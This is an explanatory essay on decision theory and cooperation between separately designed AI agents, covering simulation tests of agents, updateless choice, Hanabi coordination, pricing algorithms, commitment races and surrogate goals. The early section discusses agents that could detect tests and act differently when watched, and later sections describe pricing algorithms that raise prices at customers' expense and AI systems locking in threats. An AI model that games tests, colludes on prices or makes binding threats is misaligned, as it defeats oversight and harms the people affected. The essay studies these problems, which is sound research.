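A receiver that follows CDT and expects to return the $15 assigns a probability of one half to being the copy and one half to being the real receiver, because both see the $30. Returning the money gains its designer $15 if it is the copy and costs its designer $15 if it is real. These effects balance, so it has no reason to change its policy. If it thought it might keep the money, returning it would be strictly better, because the receiver would be more likely to be the copy and a successful test would be worth more than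 $15. Always returning the money is therefore the only stable policy, and it is also the best policy to choose in advance. The receiver reaches it without a binding commitment, by using CDT to reason about whether it is the copy or the real receiver.

This depends on the copy being unable to tell that it is a copy. Tewolde and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests. They point out that the agent must also forget whether it has already been tested, because an agent that remembers a test can infer that it is now dealing with the real world.

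The sender must also have a reason to run the test. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies a trust game in which one player can pay to test the other's AI by simulating it. If every receiver returned the money, the sender would have no reason to pay for the test, and once senders stopped testing, designers would gain by shipping receivers that keep everything. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes the resulting equilibrium, in which the sender sometimes tests and sometimes trusts without testing, and the receiver sometimes keeps everything. If a test costs $1 in the version used here, receivers return the money 90% of the time and the sender tests half the time.

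Two agents can also create this uncertainty for each other on purpose. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), they watch a simulation of their own meeting before they act. If the simulated agents didn't watch one too, an agent that saw a simulation would know that it was real and that its action could no longer influence the other agent. So the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, with a small chance each time, such as 1%, that no simulation runs and the chain ends. An agent that sees the simulated agents cooperate still can't tell whether it is itself in a simulation that other agents are watching.

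### Can CDT always reach the designer's answer this way?

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, asked how far this approach extends. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent will take one box if it thinks it is equally likely to be real or a simulation run by the predictor. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one is worth $1,000,000 more if the agent is the simulation and $1,000 less if it is real, an expected gain of $499,500.

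The same reasoning applies when the resemblance is imperfect. Suppose firm B's agent runs a copy of A's agent with probability *b* and does what the copy does, but otherwise tosses a coin. A's agent cares about A's profit and may be the real agent or the copy. With thirding, the odds of being the copy are *b* to 1, so a CDT agent cooperates if 3*b* is greater than 1, which means *b* is greater than 1/3. An EDT agent facing a partner this similar has the same threshold. With halving, a CDT agent would cooperate only if *b* were greater than 1/2, so it would sometimes defect when the best ex ante policy is to cooperate.

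In many real cases, agents resemble each other without either running a copy of the other. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe the connection with a function from the first agent's probability of cooperating to the second's. If this function changes smoothly, the first agent can always treat the second as if it were running simulations, at least for small changes to the first agent's own policy. The policy that is best ex ante is then stable under CDT.

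Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, she behaves as if each time she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation. Three policies are stable: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best ex ante. The 36% policy is the worst of all possible policies, even though it is stable.

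Such beliefs may not be reasonable. A predictor might judge you from your past behaviour without simulating anything, and then it is hard to see why you should think you are inside the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. It may need to include agents that see slightly different things. If it identifies only with agents that see exactly what it sees, twins wearing differently coloured shoes are not in the same position, and the argument for cooperating fails.

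The approach also fails when the other agent's response can change abruptly. Suppose B's agent cooperates if A's policy is to cooperate at least half the time, and otherwise defects. A's best policy is then to cooperate exactly half the time, which earns 3.5. A CDT agent will randomise only if it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the probability it assigns to influencing B must be exactly high enough to offset the gain from defecting. That probability would have to vary with the payoffs, but an agent's belief about where it is shouldn't depend on them. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy stable in every case of this kind.

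### Choosing by earlier beliefs

An updateless agent identifies the policy that would have been best, judged by its earlier beliefs, and follows it. It doesn't try to work out where it might be, and unlike a resolute agent, it doesn't need to have made a plan beforehand.

A problem adapted from Parfit shows the difference. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people offers to take you to town if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. You have no money on you, and nobody can make you pay later. If you wouldn't pay, the driver can tell and leaves you behind. Now suppose you have reached the town and are at a cash machine, deciding whether to pay.

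A CDT agent keeps the money because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent keeps it too, because it already knows it has been rescued and paying would be no further evidence of that. Both agents would therefore have died in the desert. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying was worth far more than $1,000.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, is harder to accept. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, you know that paying gets you nothing. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

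Under Gauthier's later test, you should carry out a plan only while you are better off than if you had never adopted it. So the hitchhiker should pay, because the plan saved his life, but the person who sees tails should refuse, because all the plan does for them is lose $100. An updateless agent does not distinguish between the two cases, because it judges a policy by its average result over everything that might have happened.

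Several theories develop this idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out one of them, functional decision theory, in 2018. Under this theory, you should pay the driver in the desert because the driver's prediction depends on the function that produces your decision. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive decision theory, under which you should do what you would have bound yourself to do if you could have chosen from the start.

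These theories differ in two separate ways. The first is what they treat as varying with your choice: only its effects, everything correlated with it, or every output of the same function. The second is whether you choose using your present beliefs or earlier ones. A functional decision theorist who uses present beliefs, and already knows that the coin landed tails, may still refuse to pay the mugger.

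| | CDT | EDT | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| **Hitchhiker, once in town** | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| **Counterfactual mugging, after tails** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The same difference arises when an agent reads its partner's program. Suppose A's agent has found that B's agent will cooperate because it predicted that A's agent would. CDT and EDT both recommend defecting, which gets A 4 instead of 3. An updateless agent cooperates, because a policy of defecting here would have led B's agent to defect too, leaving A with 1. It defects if B's agent would have cooperated in any case.

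### The Bomb objection

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill published a thought experiment meant to show that functional decision theory goes badly wrong. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the Left box, which will burn you to death if you take that box. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs you $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left if it expected you to take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. It makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person alive, so your choice affects nobody else.

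Functional decision theory and updateless choice both recommend taking Left, even though the obvious choice is to take Right and pay the $100. Someone whose policy is to take Right always loses $100, while someone who takes Left almost always finds an empty box and loses nothing, with one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. Judged in advance, Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to you.

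MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory, and Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, has called recommendations of this kind insane. They think how rarely people face the bomb is irrelevant, because you are facing it, you know exactly what each box will do to you, and taking one of them costs only $100.

Defenders reply that an agent whose policy is to take Left will almost never see a bomb, while agents who take Right pay $100 every time. That is true of the policy, but MacAskill objects to the act of taking Left once you see the bomb. Some defenders add that if the predictor worked by showing a simulated bomb to a copy of you, you might be that copy. Taking Left would then harm nobody and would save the real you $100. A critic can rule this out by stipulating that the predictor used some other method and that you are certainly real.

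Another reply is to give up the claim that taking Left is rational. On this view, updateless and functional decision theory are about what to commit to, and CDT or EDT can still be right about which act is rational when no commitment applies. Almost everyone agrees that if you can bind yourself to pay the driver while you are still in the desert, you should. You could likewise bind yourself, before meeting any predictor, to act in every future case as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act. Burning to death would then be a very unlikely result of a good commitment, much as Parfit's drugged man might do something disastrous after rationally deciding to take the drug.

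That reply largely answers the Bomb objection for a designer, who has to choose a policy and can accept a tiny risk for a nearly certain saving. It is a weaker answer for an agent that never made such a commitment and is now at the cash machine, because it doesn't explain why paying would be rational for that agent.

The two interpretations also differ on when the commitment has to be made. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on the agent's genes. Cooper and colleagues point out that a CDT agent would then see no benefit in committing itself to one box after its birth, because committing would not change the prediction. An updateless agent can reason from a standpoint before its birth and take one box anyway. A designer who follows CDT can install a policy of one-boxing to influence anyone who will later examine the agent's code, but gains nothing from doing so against a predictor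 that has already made its forecast from an earlier model.

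## What does judging a policy by joint payoffs settle?

So far, the best policy has mostly meant the one that earns the most for a single designer. Many people who want cooperative agents would instead judge a policy by the joint payoff of all the agents or of everyone they serve. A slight difference between the agents' goals was enough to ruin the result in the Traveler's Dilemma, but agents can also fail when they share a goal exactly. Judging by joint payoff does seem to remove the conflict between planning ahead and choosing on the spot, because agents that all want the highest joint payoff have no reason to exploit each other.

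### Two agents with the same goal

Donald Regan, a philosopher and legal scholar, gave a simple example in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two agents each have a button, and both care only about the total value they produce:

| | B pushes | B doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **A doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither agent pushes its button, each is doing the best it can given what the other does, because pushing alone would reduce the payoff from 6 to 0. Both are then perfect act utilitarians, meaning that each chooses the act with the best consequences, yet they get 6 when they could have had 10 by both pushing. An agent that thinks the other will push with probability *p* expects 10*p* from pushing and 6(1 − *p*) from not pushing, so it pushes only if *p* exceeds 3/8. If each agent puts the chance at 30%, neither will push, and neither will see a reason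 to change its choice.

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither agent in this game gains by stopping once both are going to push, so a designer doesn't have to bind them. Deciding in advance only determines which of the two equilibria they reach. If both agents follow the rule "always push", they reach the one where both push, but an agent that follows it alongside one that doesn't push gets 0 when it could have had 6.

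Regan wanted a theory that avoids both failures. He called a theory adaptable if the agents who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best result possible given what everybody else does. He proved that no theory that judges agents only by their acts can be adaptable. His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, therefore prescribes a procedure. An agent holds itself ready to cooperate, finds out who else is ready, predicts what the remaining agents will do, and then does its part in the best plan for the group. Two agents who follow this procedure both push. If an agent following it finds that the other is not cooperating and won't push, it doesn't push either, and they still get 6. Regan faced the same circularity that later troubled Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

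### Harsanyi's case for rules

The economist John Harsanyi argued in a series of papers from 1977 that moral people should choose rules instead of separate acts. In one of his examples, 1,000 people all want a valuable measure to pass, voting is a small inconvenience, and the measure passes only if they all vote. An act utilitarian votes only if she is fairly sure that the other 999 will. Even if each of them is independently 99% likely to vote, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000, so staying at home can look right to everyone. A rule utilitarian votes because she follows the rule that would have the best results if all rule utilitarians followed it.

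Harsanyi treated this as an ordinary maximisation problem with one added constraint, that all rule utilitarians use the same strategy. The best shared strategy can be random. For example, if the measure needed only 800 votes, everyone should vote with a probability somewhat above 80%. The measure would then be very likely to pass, and many people could stay home.

The constraint resembles superrationality, but it doesn't depend on predicting that the others think alike, because Harsanyi made it part of the definition of moral reasoning. Critics of rule utilitarianism, following the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, call it rule worship to keep a rule when you can see that breaking it would do more good. For example, your vote is wasted if you know that one of the other voters is ill in bed. Harsanyi's version can handle this case, because the best rule for those who follow it is chosen taking everyone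 else's behaviour as given.

He also argued that an act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it would do slightly more good. Because other people can't rely on her promises, they make fewer plans that depend on them. As in the trust game, a known policy changes what others do. In the voting example, nobody sees anyone else's rule, so adopting one doesn't change what others do. The only argument for the rule there is that the voters should regard their choice as shared.

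### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed that idea into a theory of team reasoning. An agent usually asks "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?" A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out the best combination of acts, and does its own part. In Regan's game, a team reasoner pushes. It decides this when it acts, without an earlier plan or a binding promise, and it doesn't have to believe that its choice is evidence about the other agent's choice.

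A team reasoner needs some reason to think that the other agent is reasoning as a member of the same team. Sugden made this a condition of acting on team reasoning. Bacharach instead included in the calculation the probability, ω, that any given agent is a team reasoner. Suppose that in Regan's game, agents that aren't team reasoners don't push their buttons. If team reasoners push, the expected result is 10ω² + 6(1 − ω)². If they don't, it is 6. Pushing is therefore the better policy only when ω exceeds 3/4.

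The answer can still depend on when the agent does the calculation. An agent that already knows it is a team reasoner may compare 10ω with 6 and decide to push whenever ω exceeds 0.6. At ω = 0.7, it would push, although that policy is worth only 5.44 ex ante. Its calculation leaves out the cases in which the other agent is a team reasoner and it is not, where pushing also does damage. The absent-minded driver had the same kind of difficulty when he worked out the value of his plan when he was already on the road.

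In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a team reasoner that maximises the sum of payoffs cooperates whatever ω is, so without Sugden's condition it is as exploitable as a prosocial agent.

### Policies that work only with the partner they trained with

In Regan's game, the best combination of acts is obvious. In larger games, designers usually must train agents to find a good policy, and several policies may be equally good but incompatible. Researchers on zero-shot coordination study agents that must work together the first time they meet. The agents' designers may agree on a training method beforehand but can't compare the policies it produces. An agent's self-play score is what it achieves with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score is what it achieves with a partner from a separate training run.

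Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difference between playing with a training partner and playing with a stranger. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Agents from different training runs usually settle on different levers, because nothing distinguishes the nine, and average about 0.11 when paired. Strangers should pull the 0.9 lever, but a pair of agents optimising its own joint score would not choose it.

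The card game Hanabi shows how large the loss can be. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to help the team play its cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 points with their own partners but 2.52 with partners from other training runs, because they had invented private codes. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card".

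In the Other-Play method, each agent trains with a partner for whom the colours have been shuffled at random, so the two can't rely on a code that depends on a particular colour. Together with an extra training task about which cards are playable, this raised the cross-play score to 22.07, compared with 17.65 for the extra task alone. When 20 members of a board game club played with the agents, they averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

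Other-Play works less well with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a method whose basic version uses no conventions. Its agents score lower than Other-Play agents with their own partners, but their scores barely drop with strangers.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, nearly closed the gap in Hanabi with a much simpler change. Standard training includes a small bonus for keeping choices random, and they made it several times larger. After training, each agent always takes the action it rates highest. They also proved that, for an idealised learner, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy.

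| Training method | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play (2020)** | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-Play with extra task (2020)** | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| **Other-Play (2021)** | 3 | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| **Off-Belief Learning, basic version (2021)** | 3 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| **Small randomness bonus (2025)** | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| **Larger randomness bonus (2025)** | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
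| **Small randomness bonus (2025)** | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| **Larger randomness bonus (2025)** | 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

With four players, the agents that scored best when playing with each other were close to useless with anyone else. A designer who looked only at the joint score in training would have picked those agents.

Forkel and colleagues use a game about a pet to show that the larger bonus doesn't work everywhere. Alice sees whether the pet is a cat or a dog. She can send Bob a meaningless light signal for free, show him the pet, which takes 3 points from their joint payoff, or quit, which earns them 1. If she doesn't quit, Bob guesses, and they gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Strangers do best if Alice shows Bob the pet, which leaves them with 7, and training with a large bonus finds this policy. If showing the pet takes 8 points instead, it still leaves them with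 2, but the training leads Alice to quit. While Bob's guesses are still partly random, she can't count on him to make showing the pet worthwhile. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

Separate designers would also write their own code, but most of these experiments compare runs of a single program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied the technical details of Other-Play in Yokai to produce 22 versions, and dropped 11 that played badly even with their own partners. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired with agents from the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from a different one. The small difference is encouraging for designers who have agreed on a method, but a single team wrote all the versions, and the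 test covered only one game and one method.

Language models don't usually learn Hanabi by playing it with copies of themselves. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from around 2025, and the best scored roughly 15 to 18. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that combined o4-mini with one Grok-3-mini scored in between, so mixing models did little harm to the team's score. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Mixed teams may do well because both models know the game from the same human writing about it and have no private conventions that could conflict.

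### Three ways to measure a joint payoff

When the agents' goals differ, the designers also have to decide how to combine their payoffs. Suppose two firms' agents must settle on one of three plans for a joint project, and both firms get 0 if the agents pursue different plans:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Sum | Product | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lopsided plan** | 6 | 1 | **7** | 6 | 1 |
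| **Middle plan** | 4 | 2 | 6 | **8** | 2 |
| **Equal plan** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 | **2.5** |

The utilitarian measure adds the payoffs and selects the lopsided plan. The Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies each side's gain over having no deal and selects the middle plan. The egalitarian measure ranks plans by their smallest gain and selects the equal plan. If the firms can use a lottery, Gauthier's standard of fairness selects one that yields the middle plan about 82% of the time and the lopsided plan otherwise, so that each firm expects about 73% of the most it could hope for.

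Mutual cooperation scores best on all of these measures in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, so "cooperate" sounds like a complete instruction in that game. Because every plan in the new table is Pareto efficient, telling the agents to avoid waste doesn't determine which plan they should choose either.

The sum and the egalitarian measure also depend on the units. Suppose B's payoffs were recorded in a unit one fifth the size, so that the plans gave B 5, 10 and 12.5. The equal plan would then have the highest sum, and the lopsided plan would score highest on the egalitarian measure. The middle plan would still have the highest Nash product, because every product would be multiplied by five. Two firms can compare their profits in dollars, but an agent acting for a hospital and one acting for a museum have no common unit. One drawback of the Nash product is that improving the available options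 can leave one side worse off.

Harsanyi defended using the sum by appealing to impartiality. If you had an equal chance of being either firm, you would expect 3.5 from the lopsided plan, 3 from the middle plan and 2.5 from the equal plan. Designers can actually be in this position. If two firms fix their agents' policies before either knows which of them will be in A's position, both expect to earn most from a policy of maximising the sum. Agreement is easier the earlier they choose, because a firm that already knows it is B gets 1 from that policy and would prefer either of the other plans.

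### When agents follow different measures

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when designers choose different measures of joint payoffs and train their agents separately. They call this normative disagreement, and it can arise even when every designer has picked an impartial measure in good faith.

In their simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options. They get 4 and 1 if both choose the first, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The sum is highest with 4 and 1, the egalitarian measure is highest with 2 and 2, and the Nash product is highest when a coin toss decides between the two outcomes.

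In a more complicated game, played on a grid, the players can pick up some coins only by moving onto them together. These coins benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also take certain other coins alone. Their total payoff is highest if they collect only the joint coins. Under a measure that penalises inequality, the player who benefits less should sometimes take a coin alone, and the other should let this happen.

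Stastny and colleagues trained agents to cooperate according to one of these two measures and to punish partners that defected. They scored each pair from 0, for a breakdown of cooperation, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the measures. In the grid game, pairs of separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the sum and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.92 or 0.12, depending on which agent used which measure. A likely reason is that each agent's own measure gives it a higher payoff than its partner's measure would in the low-scoring pairing, and a lower payoff in the high-scoring one. Separately trained agents generally cooperated when the same methods were used on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game.

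Cooperation failed partly because agents mistook a different idea of fairness for defection. When the disadvantaged player took a coin for itself, a partner that judged play by the sum of payoffs punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built "norm-adaptive" agents, which have a list of acceptable measures. If the partner's behaviour fits another measure on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Replacing the inequality-averse agent in the bad pairing with one that accepted both measures raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no measure.

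But other agents can take advantage of this flexibility. If A's agent accepts any of the three plans in the table and B's accepts only the equal one, each firm gets 2.5. B's designer gains from this stubbornness, and A's designer has the same reason to insist on the lopsided plan, but if both insist, the firms get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues show that no design removes this trade-off. Suppose A's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to the lopsided plan, while B's plays its part in one that leads to the equal plan. A can't get more than 2.5, because then A would gain by departing alone from the equal-plan equilibrium, which no player can do in an equilibrium. For the same reason, B can't get more than 1. If an agent does better than this against partners with other norms, somebody can exploit it.

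The designers might instead agree on a procedure for choosing the plan. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* considers two agents that could each threaten the other over a prize. Each commits to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. This works if both calculate the split in the same way, but fails if they use different bargaining rules or slightly different payoff estimates. The agenda therefore suggests committing to a fuller procedure, such as taking turns to make offers.

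However, a procedure is not neutral. Economists have shown that two equally patient players who alternate offers with very short delays reach approximately the division that maximises the Nash product. Of the three plans above, the middle one maximises it, so a designer who insists on the equal plan also has reason to reject the procedure. Designers can also disagree about the rules for choosing among norms, which Stastny and colleagues call higher-order norms.

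### Payoffs of people outside the game

Even if both designers agree on a measure, it may leave somebody out. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms can be a problem. Some approaches to AI safety also depend on AI systems competing with each other.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay model firms that can commit to algorithms that set their prices in response to a rival's. Some firms can also update their prices more often than others. Prices rise above the competitive level even though the firms never agree on anything. In a simple example with invented numbers, two sellers have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32.

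Now suppose seller B's software can reply at once to any price A sets, and always chooses the most profitable reply. A knows that if it raises its price, B will raise its own by a smaller amount, so A charges about 4.29 and B charges 4.07. Both earn more than 32, and B, the faster seller, has the lower price and the higher profit. Brown and MacKay found that among five online retailers of allergy medicines, those with faster pricing technology also charged less. They estimated that pricing algorithms raised average prices there by about 5%.

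B can do better still by committing to an algorithm that matches A's price. A's sales then equal 12 minus its price, so it charges 6, and each seller earns 36. Their joint profit of 72 is the most they could earn if they merged. B needs the commitment because, with A charging 6, it could earn 40.5 by cutting its own price to 4.5. Like the receiver who returns $15, B gains from a policy it would prefer to break when it acts.

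This policy is a success by any joint measure that covers only the sellers, who together earn 8 more than when both charged 4. But their customers lose 28, so a sum that includes them falls by 20. The same problem arises when a designer simply tells an agent to care about the other agent's payoff. That instruction gets the work done in the software project, but it also raises the price in a shop.

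Whether such a price is illegal depends mostly on how the sellers arrived at it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a seller that decides on its own to match a rival's price has not made such an agreement. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms are responsible for what their pricing algorithms do, but an infringement still requires some form of coordination.

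States have gone further on shared software. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. The state also made it easier for plaintiffs to bring such cases. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts software that coordinates rents among landlords. These rules cover firms that set prices through a common program, so they don't clearly reach seller B, which wrote its own matching algorithm, used only public prices and never communicated with A.

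## What happens when separate designers commit to incompatible policies?

Two designers who insist on different plans for a joint project can both end up with nothing, even if either plan would have been better for both than no deal. The danger is greater when they or their agents can make irreversible commitments, because each side then has a reason to commit before it knows what the other has done.

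### The race to commit first

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems contest a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. With a resource worth 10 and invented payoffs, their choice looks like this:

| | B demands 60% | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60%** | −5, −5 | 6, 4 |
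| **A stays flexible** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

A flexible system accepts 40% of the resource when it meets a fixed demand, and two flexible systems split the resource evenly. Two fixed demands add up to 120%, so the successors fight and each loses 5.

If A could see that B had committed, A would stay flexible and take 4. But suppose each system needs a day to verify what the other has done. A commits at noon on Monday. B checks that evening, cannot yet verify A's commitment, and commits too. By Tuesday night both know that their successors will fight, and neither can change its own successor.

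This can happen even if neither system is reckless. If A thinks B will commit on the same day with probability *p*, committing gives A an expected 6 − 11*p* and staying flexible gives it 5 − *p*, so committing is better when *p* is below 10%. If both systems put the chance at 5%, both commit and each loses 5. Faster verification makes a collision less likely, but a system that commits first still gets 6.

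Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who choose only by expected consequences are prone to such races, and called them both bullies and cowards. Such an agent commits whenever it expects others to give in. It also gives in to another agent's commitment once it can no longer change it, because it ignores how the situation came about.

The order that matters is the one in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events. An agent that studies another before committing may discover the other's commitment and give in to it, so it has a reason to commit before it looks. Updateless choice doesn't remove the problem, because adopting it amounts to making many commitments at once, and a real agent still has to decide how long to think about game theory before adopting it. Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly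 held" and was not certain that the problem is big.

### Can agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI may commit before it understands the danger of a collision, because each agent benefits from committing before the others, even though all would benefit from learning more first. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he points out that people can't rewrite their own code to make sure they carry out a threat. AI systems may also find it easier to prove that they are committed, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These arguments make commitment races plausible, but they don't show how often one would happen.

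Conditional demands seem to solve only part of the problem. Each system could demand 60% but back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. Two such systems would split the resource evenly. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, a system that is known to back down gives others a reason to make high demands. Like the flexible system in the table, it gets 4 from an opponent that won't back down. The systems therefore face the original choice again, now between a demand they can revoke and one they can't.

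Agents can make incompatible commitments even when they can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody gets anything. A program could hold out for its own principal's favourite slot but yield to an assistant that always demands the other principal's favourite. If each designer expects the other to submit that program, each does best by submitting one that always demands its own principal's favourite. Both do so, and the meeting never takes place. Programs that read each other's code are safe from such failures only if their designers correctly predict what the others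 will submit.

A rule could prevent accidental conflicts by delaying each commitment until the other side has had time to verify it, and by cancelling commitments that are incompatible. If both systems register a demand for 60% on Monday, they find out on Tuesday and go back to negotiating with nothing lost. But this helps only if neither system can commit in any other way, because one that secretly binds its successor outside the rule gets its 60% from one that waits. Somebody has to enforce the rule, and both systems have to accept it before either commits. The rule also doesn't resolve the disagreement, since each system can register the same demand again.

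An agent might instead commit to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand. Kokotajlo worries that two agents could do this with slightly different ideas of what is unfair. In the earlier choice between three plans for a joint project, the Nash product gives the firms 4 and 2, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which matches Gauthier's standard of fairness here, gives them about 4.36 and 1.82. If A's agent punishes any offer below 4.36 and B's agent punishes any offer below 2, no division satisfies both, and the agents would fight even though the rules differ by less than 0.4 for either firm.

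### Safe Pareto improvements

All these remedies require the parties to settle who gets what. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked what players can gain without settling that. In their model, each player delegates a game to a representative it trusts to play well. By default, the players tell their representatives to play the original game as well as they can. The players can instead agree to have the representatives consider only some of the available acts and value the outcomes differently than the players do.

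Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game. An ordinary Pareto improvement only has to improve on one particular outcome, so the players have to know which outcome they would otherwise have reached.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea with a Demand Game. This version uses the payoffs from the 60% example. Each system sends a representative, who decides whether to demand 60% or stay flexible, and whether to come armed. If both come armed, the payoffs are those in the table. If both come unarmed, the payoffs are the same except when both demand 60%. In that case there is no deal, and each side gets 0 instead of −5. If only one is armed, its side takes the whole resource and gets 10, while the other side loses 8.

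Coming armed is better whatever the other representative does, so by default both come armed and play the game in the table. Suppose the owners agree to send them unarmed and change nothing else. A collision then does less damage, so the representatives risk one more often. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each demands 60% with probability 20%, up from 10% when armed. Disarming alone therefore lowers each owner's average payoff from 4.9 to 4.8.

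The owners therefore add an instruction to treat an unarmed collision as if it cost 5. The unarmed game now looks exactly like the armed one to the representatives, so they should play it the same way. If they would have reached 6 and 4, they still do. If they would have fought and lost 5 each, their owners now get 0 each. In the equilibrium with randomising, the average payoff rises to 4.95. The owners don't have to predict which equilibrium will occur to know that the instruction can't leave them worse off.

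This reasoning assumes that the representatives never choose a strictly dominated act and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the acts and the scale of the payoffs.

An agreement to split the resource evenly would also avoid the fight, but the owners might not accept it. Suppose each owner is 95% sure that the other's representative will give in to a demand for 60%. Each then expects 5.45 from making that demand, so each refuses an even split worth 5. Together they expect 10.9 from a resource worth 10, so no division can satisfy both. Under the changed instructions each expects 5.7, so both can accept those instructions without finding out which of them is wrong.

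### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A single designer can use the same idea against threats. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its principal cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to succeed and would cost her the same to carry out, but Bob would lose nothing if she did. If the advertisements would do $500 of damage and his agent refuses her demand 40% of the time, Bob saves an average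 of $200 per threat.

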